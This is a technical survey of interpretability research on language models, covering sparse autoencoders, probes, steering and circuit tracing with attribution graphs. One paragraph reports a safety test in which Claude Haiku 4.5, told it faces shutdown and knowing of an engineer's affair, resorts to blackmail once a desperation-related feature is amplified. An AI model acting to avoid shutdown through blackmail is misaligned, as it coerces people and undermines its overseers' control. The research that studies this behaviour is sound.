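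Whichever design they use, researchers must choose the dictionary's size, its sparsity and the layer it describes. Korznikov and colleagues worked mainly on layer 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They used 73,728 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, and trained versions with between 80 and 320 latents active per token. Shi and colleagues report evidence that allowing too few active latents causes latents to mix correlated features, and that allowing too many causes other bad mixtures. The layer matters because a dictionary can only describe what the model represents at that layer.

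Researchers can also choose how much text each description covers. Ordinary SAEs describe one token at a time. In June 2026, Anthropic reported on a version that describes the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. In one exchange, the assistant incorrectly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The most active per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic, but the most active turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. The turn-averaged latents were worse for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74 per cent correct, against 95 per cent for the per-token latents), but a language model judge preferred them as a full description of the turn 77 per cent of the time.

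### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

A larger dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. This is called feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. The model may make these finer distinctions, but splitting can also happen when it does not. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary.

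Absorption is a bigger problem for studying reuse. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for female names and a narrower one for the name "Lily". On the word "Lily", both could be active at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sum in the sparsity term. But the "Lily" latent could also supply both directions while the general latent stays at zero. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sum falls to about 1.4, the length of the vector sum of the two perpendicular directions. Training therefore tends to produce a general latent that detects female names other than "Lily", even though the model itself still treats the name the same way.

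*A is for Absorption* (2024) found such gaps in dictionaries for Gemma models, using the first letter of a word as the test property. In Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" carried the information instead. Removing it cut the correct letter's advantage over the other letters by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the general latent could wrongly conclude that the model uses a different computation to spell "short" than to spell other S words. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Shi and colleagues report that a newer design, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations independently, reduced a measure of absorption in Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05.

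Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that a larger dictionary contains some latents that a smaller one missed, but also many that are combinations of simpler latents. If dictionaries recovered the model's true units, the larger one should contain everything in the smaller one plus whatever the smaller one missed. Adding the novel latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the smaller one's error by about 10 per cent. The evidence for combinations came from training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for GPT-2. Its 2,304 entries accounted for 55 per cent of the variation among those directions, with about four entries active for each. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for a different method or choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task.

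Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. They found that 30 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. Leask and colleagues found close counterparts for 94 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the setting and the matching criterion differ.

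The latents that do not recur may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring latents carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others respond mostly to rare surface forms and have little effect individually. As a group, however, they occupy similar low-dimensional spaces in each run, which suggests that different runs represent the same information along different axes.

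Any count of shared latents also depends on what "the same feature" means. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare latents by direction, by the inputs that activate them, and by their effect on the output. They prove that direction and activation can disagree completely. For example, a comma latent and a question-mark latent could have identical directions but never be active on the same token, and two latents with perpendicular directions could always be active together. Claims of reuse depend on effects on the output, so matching directions or activations cannot establish them.

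Some features may need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues review work that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles, each in a two-dimensional plane. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, patching only the plane had most of the effect of patching the whole layer. An SAE tends to cover such a curve with many latents, each active on a small stretch, so someone could describe every latent accurately and still miss the circle. Researchers still dispute whether the circle is one two-dimensional feature, since twelve correlated one-dimensional features, one for each month, can form a similar circle when a network represents them in only a few dimensions.

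### Interpretable latents without learned features

Latents are too numerous to check by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe each one from examples of text that activate it. They then test whether a model can use the description to predict where the latent will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to the Pythia series of open models after replacing their trained weights with random numbers. These networks had learned nothing, but latents from the larger ones scored about as well as those from the trained models.

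Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even amplify. A latent that responds to the word "Paris" would then accurately describe the input without showing anything about what the model learned to compute. They did find that latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas latents in random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

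Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and randomised part of the dictionary. In one version, they fixed all the directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let the directions move only slightly from random starting points. These partly random dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting named concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more frequent than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most frequent, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance.

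These results are stronger evidence against the scores than against the method. A dictionary with random directions still learns when to activate them, and Shi and colleagues note that such dictionaries did much worse than dictionaries with trained directions at controlling a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers should run the random controls on whichever test they base a claim on.

### Three meanings of "entangled"

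People who call a model's features entangled may mean any of these:

- Single neurons respond to many features.
- The directions of different features overlap.
- Changing one concept also changes others.

A model can have the first of these without the third. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both neurons respond to both features, so changing one neuron disturbs both features. But the directions are perpendicular, so adding any amount of one feature leaves the reading of the other unchanged. This is the one-feature-per-neuron layout rotated by 45 degrees, and no information is lost.

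Overlapping directions can cause interference, though not on every input. In the 120-degree layout, suppose only feature 2 is active, with a reading of 1. Adding $w_1$ to strengthen feature 1 lowers feature 2's reading to 0.5. If feature 2 had been absent, the ReLU would have removed the error.

Concepts can also change together when each has its own latents. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then trained SAEs on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents tracked only one concept, although a concept was typically spread over about ten. By the usual correlational measures, the concepts were well separated.

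Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by raising one latent at a time and observing the effect on the output. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment or past tense, they set the latent that correlated best with it to five times its maximum activation. They defined selectivity as the size of the effect on the intended value divided by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. On Gemma-2-2B, with the concepts nearly uncorrelated in the training data, mean selectivity was 0.25 for a standard ReLU autoencoder and 0.45 for a TopK one. For the ReLU autoencoder, the side effects together were about four times as large as the intended effect. That total covers at least seven values, so each side effect may still be smaller than the intended one. Setting a latent this high may also cause some of the side effects.

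However, the latents did not interfere with each other. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the result almost exactly matched the sum of their separate effects. But each latent affected several concepts by itself. So showing that two features occupy separate spaces, or that their effects add up, does not show that steering can change one concept without changing the other.

### From represented to used

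A researcher who knows which property to look for can use a probe, usually a linear classifier trained to predict the property from the model's activations. A successful linear probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a linear function can extract. But the probe may rely on something else that correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that could appear to detect grammatical categories when it actually detects which word is present, since a given word usually belongs to a particular category.

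*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorising words, and that a control task measures how much of its success could come from this. The researcher assigns a random label to each word and trains a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does almost as well as the first, the first probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents the feature.

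Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models represent relations such as which broader category something belongs to. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers could often recover the relation with reasonable accuracy, but changing the directions they had identified only weakly affected the words the model predicted. In two Llama models, both accuracy and causal effect were relatively high.

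Probes can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that showed the objects changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer, so a search that relied on probes would have picked the wrong layer.

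Even finding a latent that points in the right direction may not be enough, because the latent might not activate when the feature is present. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts with a probe direction that affects behaviour and examines whether the SAE latents closest to it carry that effect. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test in which 2 of 22 known features with closely matching latents had a latent that never activated when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, the number rose to as many as 17.

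To ablate a feature, a researcher removes its direction from the activation or sets its latent to zero. Some features are easy to detect but have little effect when ablated. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which ablating a single neuron that detected French text raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model may have backups for this neuron, so it could still use information about whether a text is French despite the small effect.

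Steering tests whether a feature can produce a behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge, and it mentioned the bridge in response to almost any question. This showed that the latent could affect the output rather than merely correlate with the topic. But amplifying a latent far beyond its normal range doesn't show what it does at normal strength. Anthropic acknowledged that explaining how the model uses the features would also require finding their circuits.

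Olah and colleagues made circuits part of the evidence for a feature. Three of their seven arguments for curve detectors concern the wiring: what builds the detector, which later features use it, and whether a hand-built copy behaves like the original. Such evidence concerns the network's normal operation, which ablation and steering disturb. The wiring can also reveal a second meaning that the examples missed, because the neuron would need other inputs to respond to it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one in the curve detectors' weights, but they could not explain the role of many smaller weights, so they did not rule out a rare second meaning.

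### Using connections to predict which features steer

In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic tested whether a feature's outgoing connections help predict its effect on behaviour. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate the computation of MLP blocks. In one example, the prompt asked for the colour of grass in one word, and two features with similar descriptions were active. Both responded to text about green and directly favoured green-related words as output. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changed nothing.

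Features A and B differed in which later features they influenced. Goel and colleagues ranked these later features by the strength of the connection, weighted by how often the connected features are active together. Feature A mainly influenced features for the hexadecimal codes that specify colors on web pages. Feature B influenced features for naming colors, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that feature A should matter when the model is asked for a color's hex code. When they asked for the hex value of green and inhibited feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

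They then assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and varied the information it received. The score was

$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

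A score of 0 means the correct feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus its main downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.8, and 0.355 to about 2.4, where guessing would give 3. The usual descriptions were only slightly better than guessing, and the connections improved the result modestly. Ten groups are too few to estimate that improvement with much confidence, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary. The researchers also picked these features because they looked alike, so the usual descriptions may work better on features in general.

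The same approach helped in a safety test. Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that learns it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation, but only one connected to features that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when strengthened.

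The two green features show how easily someone could wrongly claim reuse. Feature A is active both when the model names the color of grass and when it writes a hex code, so someone comparing active features would count it as shared. But inhibiting it affected only the hex code, so a claim that a model uses a feature needs to specify the task.

### Are features the units of the computation?

A feature can be easy to interpret, and even have causal effects, without being a variable in the program that the network runs, although researchers often speak as if features were such variables. For example, a hypothetical model opens letters with "Bonjour", "Salut", "Hello" or "Hi". It might represent two properties, language and formality, and combine them to choose the word. One could also describe the model with four features, such as "formal French" and "informal English", or even with a separate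 feature for each of 20 test prompts. All three descriptions can account for the model's behaviour on those prompts.

An SAE's latents need not match the steps in the model's own computation. For example, the sparsity term can favour a single "formal French" latent over separate "formal" and "French" latents, because a formal French letter then activates one latent instead of two. As the dictionary grows, its latents might go from representing the two properties to representing their four combinations, and then individual prompts. The clearest examples of features that are variables in an algorithm come from small networks trained on a single mathematical task, and it is not certain that a large language model has one clean algorithm to recover.

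Latents of this kind can still be useful for testing a model. Software testers often group inputs that a program should handle alike and check a few from each group. If a model processes all formal French letters alike internally, someone looking for errors can test a few of them instead of every one. Separate items may even be the right units for some knowledge. A model probably has to memorise celebrities' birthdays one at a time, since no rule would produce them.

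A description by cases may not extend to new inputs in the way the model does. The four cases don't cover a formal letter in Spanish, but a model with a separate representation of formality might handle one correctly. A description by cases can also hide reuse. In the four-case dictionary, formal French and formal English share no latent, so the model appears to handle them separately. A researcher could check by subtracting the activation for an informal French letter from the activation for a formal one, then adding the difference to the activation for an informal English letter. If "Hi" changes to "Hello", the model has a representation of formality that works in both languages, even though no latent in the dictionary corresponds to it.

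## Tracing the circuit that connects the features

Even a correct list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might represent both "Texas" and "Austin" but still have recalled "Austin" directly from "Dallas". To trace the circuit, a researcher chooses its units, scores how much each unit or connection affects the output, and keeps those with the largest effects.

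### Choosing the units

The coarsest units are the model's components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, few enough for one person to examine. Because these are actual parts of the model, using them requires no extra training and introduces no approximation. But many heads have several functions, and an MLP block has so many that finding it in a circuit reveals little about what it contributes there.

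Neurons are also actual parts of the model, and much smaller ones. Researchers tended to avoid them because so many are polysemantic and neuron circuits seemed to be large. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 nodes, mostly sparse autoencoder features, accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. They point out that the comparison is not quite fair. Their autoencoders missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and they kept the missing part as "error" nodes, each of which holds a whole vector, whereas a neuron holds one number.

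In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a bigger problem with the comparison. The "neurons" in the earlier work were single entries in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks and in the residual stream. Single entries have no special status there, unlike inside an MLP block, where the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. When Arora and colleagues used these inner activations in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for verb agreement were about 100 times smaller than with MLP outputs. A better scoring method closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

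This removes one reason for training a dictionary, but the neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. In a study by Marks and colleagues, people rated autoencoder features as much more interpretable than neurons. Those were again the older kind of "neuron", so whether features are also more interpretable than the activations inside MLP blocks remains an open question.

Autoencoder features have another weakness as parts of a circuit. Each describes the activations at one place. To work out how a feature before an MLP block affects a feature after it, a researcher has to account for thousands of neurons in between, and the answer changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore replaced the block itself. A transcoder takes the block's input $x$ and learns to produce the block's output through a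 wide layer in which few features are active:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Each feature $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which it adds to the stream. Its direct contribution to a feature $j$ in a later transcoder, at the same position in the text, is

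$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the input, while the dot product is a fixed weight between the two features. However, a transcoder replaces the block and might produce similar outputs in a different way.

Finally, the units can be pieces of the weights, which are the same for every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reviews several attempts. One method writes a network's weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that only a few are active on any one input. Later versions work on small transformers, including GPT-2. Another method trains a model from the start with most of its weights at zero. This produces small, readable circuits but makes the model less capable, and a replication found that the circuits could misrepresent what the model does.

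### Scoring each part

Activation patching gives the most direct score. For a part with activation $a$ and a measure of behaviour $m$, such as a difference between two logits, the effect of the part is

$$m(\text{clean run with } a \text{ set to its corrupted value}) - m(\text{clean run})$$

Testing each part takes a separate run of the model, and testing the connections between parts takes many more. Because of the shared residual stream, every component has a connection, or edge, to every later one. To patch the edge from $u$ to $v$, the researcher replaces $u$'s output only where it enters $v$. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head counts as three destinations (for its query, its key and the content it moves), so patching every edge separately takes 32,491 runs for a single pair of prompts.

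Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all of these effects at once. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the score for an edge as

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $s$ is the clean prompt, and $L$ is a loss, set to $-m$. The gradient $\nabla_v L(s)$ measures how fast the loss changes when the input to $v$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference in $u$'s output between the two prompts estimates the effect of the patch. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

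The estimate fails where the loss is flat. Suppose a part's activation $z$ is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and later layers respond to it only up to 1, so that $m = \min(z, 1)$. Patching the part lowers $m$ from 1 to 0. But a small change at $z = 4$ has no effect on $m$, so the gradient and the score are both zero.

Hanna and colleagues get around this by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. They call the method EAP-IG, after the "integrated gradients" technique it borrows. With $x$ and $x'$ for the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

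$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\right)$$

If the activation in the invented example rises evenly as the input moves from corrupted to clean, then with $n = 5$ we take the gradient of $m$ at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the difference of −4 gives an estimated change of −0.8, close to the true −1. Hanna and colleagues also use five steps, which takes about five times as much computation as EAP. Marks and colleagues use a related version that blends each activation instead of the input. This version takes more computation in deeper models, because a part and the parts that depend on it must be handled separately.

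On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits that Hanna and colleagues selected with EAP-IG reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. The difference was large for verb agreement, where EAP underrated an edge the task depends on, from the token embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges for this task were empty once the researchers removed disconnected parts. EAP-IG's averaged gradient was not consistently closer to the true patching effects, so its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges better. On a task about names, circuits from both approximations levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits from actual patching quickly passed 80 per cent.

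Arora and colleagues' scoring method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. Before computing the gradient, it replaces each non-linear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. For instance, it treats the attention weights as constants. In the invented example, a straight line from zero replaces the curve, so the flat region causes no problem. In their tests, RelP generally did better than integrated gradients with ten backward passes.

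Patching and both versions of EAP need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one position by position, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) lists among the constraints on these methods. Pairs like "The parents are" and "The parent is" are easy to write, but ordinary text is much harder to pair this way. Arora and colleagues also tested a version that compares each activation with zero instead of with its value on a corrupted prompt, and neurons inside MLP blocks still gave the smallest circuits.

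### A circuit of attention heads: the indirect object

The best-known circuit at component level handles sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. One simple procedure that works is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. Their corrupted prompts had the same structure but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

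They traced the circuit backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It replaces a head's output only along routes that reach a chosen target without passing through another head, and then recomputes everything after the target. This separates a head's direct effect on the target from effects that other heads pass on. The search went as follows:

1. Three late heads had the largest direct effect in favour of "Mary". At the final position they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers. When they calculated what these heads would copy from other names, the right name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.
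2. Four earlier heads influence where the name movers attend. They attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries, which reduces attention to the first "John". Without them, the name movers attend less to "Mary".
3. These four heads depend in turn on heads that are active at the second "John" and respond to its earlier occurrence. Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the word after it.

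The third group mostly passes the second group the position of the first "John", rather than the name itself. Patching in outputs from sentences with the first "John" in a different position had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the four heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

The induction heads do their usual copying on repeated random tokens. In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate a name that the model should avoid, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens. A researcher who finds an induction head in two circuits therefore cannot assume that it contributes the same thing to both.

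The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two lower the logit of the correct name, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Eight are backup heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backups replaced them. When they set every head outside the circuit to its average, 87 per cent of the original logit difference remained.

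Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the 26 heads did not produce this result alone. The model could not do the task with every MLP block after the first disabled, and the researchers did not explain what those blocks do. The circuit did suggest when the model would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that is not repeated, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. After the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

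Researchers still use the task to try out methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets about 80 per cent of the sentences right. This is lower than the 99.3 per cent, probably because that figure measures only which of the two names scores higher.

### Circuits of sparse features

When the units are attention heads, a researcher has to design a special experiment to find out that a head passes on a position. Features come with descriptions, which makes the steps easier to read. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M chooses the verb after "The athlete that the managers like". The verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". One group of features detects whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly favours matching verbs. On a second path, features that detect the boundaries of the inserted clause help move information about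 the subject to the end of the clause. The researchers included only 86 nodes so that the circuit was small enough to label by hand, and it reproduced just 21 per cent of the model's performance.

The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" overlapped substantially with this one, although the grammar is different. Circuits for simpler phrases such as "The parents" overlapped less.

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to change what a classifier relied on. They trained it to identify people's professions from text in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced test data, its answers matched the correct profession 61.9 per cent of the time and the person's gender 87.4 per cent. Someone then inspected the features in the circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 per cent, and the match with gender fell to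 54 per cent, close to chance. The feature labels were accurate enough for someone to predict the effect of removing the features.

### Making the graph linear

Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs from a transcoder that spans layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of the MLP block there and in every later layer. If $a^{\ell}$ is the vector of feature activations at layer $\ell$, the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output is

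$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder shortens the circuits. A model may strengthen the same feature over several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer represent this as a chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one such chain contained seven steps, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder represented them with features in the first layer. On average, paths from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. But if features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer, the shorter graph does not show this.

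Simply replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a rough copy of the model. In an 18-layer test model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. For any one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make three adjustments:

- They add the difference between each MLP block's true output and its reconstruction, as an error node.
- They fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run.
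- They fix the denominators in the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the stream.

On that prompt, the adjusted copy has exactly the same outputs as the original model. Every direct effect of one feature on another is now linear, because the only non-linear step left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by a weight, and the edges into $t$ add up to its input $h_t$:

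$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a feature that promotes capital cities and 0.5 from an error node, for a total input of 5.5. If a researcher halves the "Texas" feature and holds the other inputs fixed, the graph predicts that the total will fall to 4. The researcher can then test this prediction in the original model.

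A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and about 80 per cent of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" through a path that doesn't go through the Texas features, so the model seems to combine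 a two-step inference with direct recall.

The researchers tested the graph by inhibiting features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals instead. When the researchers inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

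For the most informative test, the researchers identified features for California in a matching prompt about Oakland and swapped them into the Dallas prompt. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the shortcut, it would still have answered "Austin". Some swaps to places that are not US states also worked but needed a stronger intervention, which may mean that the later step is partly specialised for states.

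Arora and colleagues found a similar circuit in a different model without training a transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they traced 257 neurons with high scores on the Dallas question and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but changing the group for the word "state" did not. They then varied the strength of one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most cases, this could switch the answer from the capital to the state. This evidence covers many prompts, but all of them were the same kind of question.

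### What the graph leaves out

An error node has edges going out but none coming in, so the circuit can't be traced back past it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malicious code disguised with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the important nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the model's refusal. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual text like this.

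The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar people suppress those features. When the model answers a question about a familiar person, a graph of active features cannot show why, because the suppressed features are missing from it.

Freezing attention creates a larger gap because the graph doesn't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. For example, the model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but omits how the induction heads selected that word, which is their main function. On a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the options, but not how it determined that B was right. *On the Biology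 of a Large Language Model* estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and it presents only successful cases.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the stream at the querying position, a fixed matrix and the stream at the position it might attend to. If the streams are sums of features with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $u_j$, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

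$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\,(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

The largest terms show which pairs of features caused the head to attend. A second calculation measures how much each head contributed to each edge, so the researcher knows which heads to examine.

To do this, they had to give up the cross-layer transcoder, because the number of possible routes through successive attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They instead used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. But effects that pass through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so an edge may describe the model's behaviour only on inputs very close to the original prompt.

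In the "Aunt Sally" example, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because features on that word marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed those features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names. In the multiple-choice example, features marking a correct answer drew attention to option B. When the researchers moved those features to another option, the model's answer changed to that option.

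Kamath and colleagues also found heads that may do the same job in quite different contexts. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended more strongly if the colour and the fruit matched, and others if they did not. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads switched the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". In the sums, their attention scores depended partly on features for numbers spaced five apart. Pairing these features with a "5" feature raised the scores of the heads that respond to matches and lowered the scores of the heads that respond to mismatches. Pairing them with a "6" feature did the opposite. The two tasks may share a way of checking whether things fit together, but the causal evidence comes only from the banana question, because the researchers report no intervention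 on the sums.

### Why one graph cannot show reuse

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. Its edges depend on that prompt's activations and attention patterns, so the same two features could be strongly connected in one graph and unconnected in another. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. One prompt cannot show whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature, or whether English surnames would activate it too.

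Comparing graphs for several prompts helps, but it can make a shared computation look like several separate ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that promoted the word in all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features were more specialised in larger transcoders. Grouping features by hand can hide these differences, since two graphs may both have a box labelled "say during" that contains different features.

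Alternatively, researchers can read the fixed weights between features, which apply to every prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, the weight between two features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder direction with the sum of everything the earlier feature adds in the layers between. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model does not store it as a separate number. Some of these weights can be interpreted. For instance, features for "harmful requests" in Claude 3.5 Haiku receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm, as one would expect if the model handles those harms together after a certain point.

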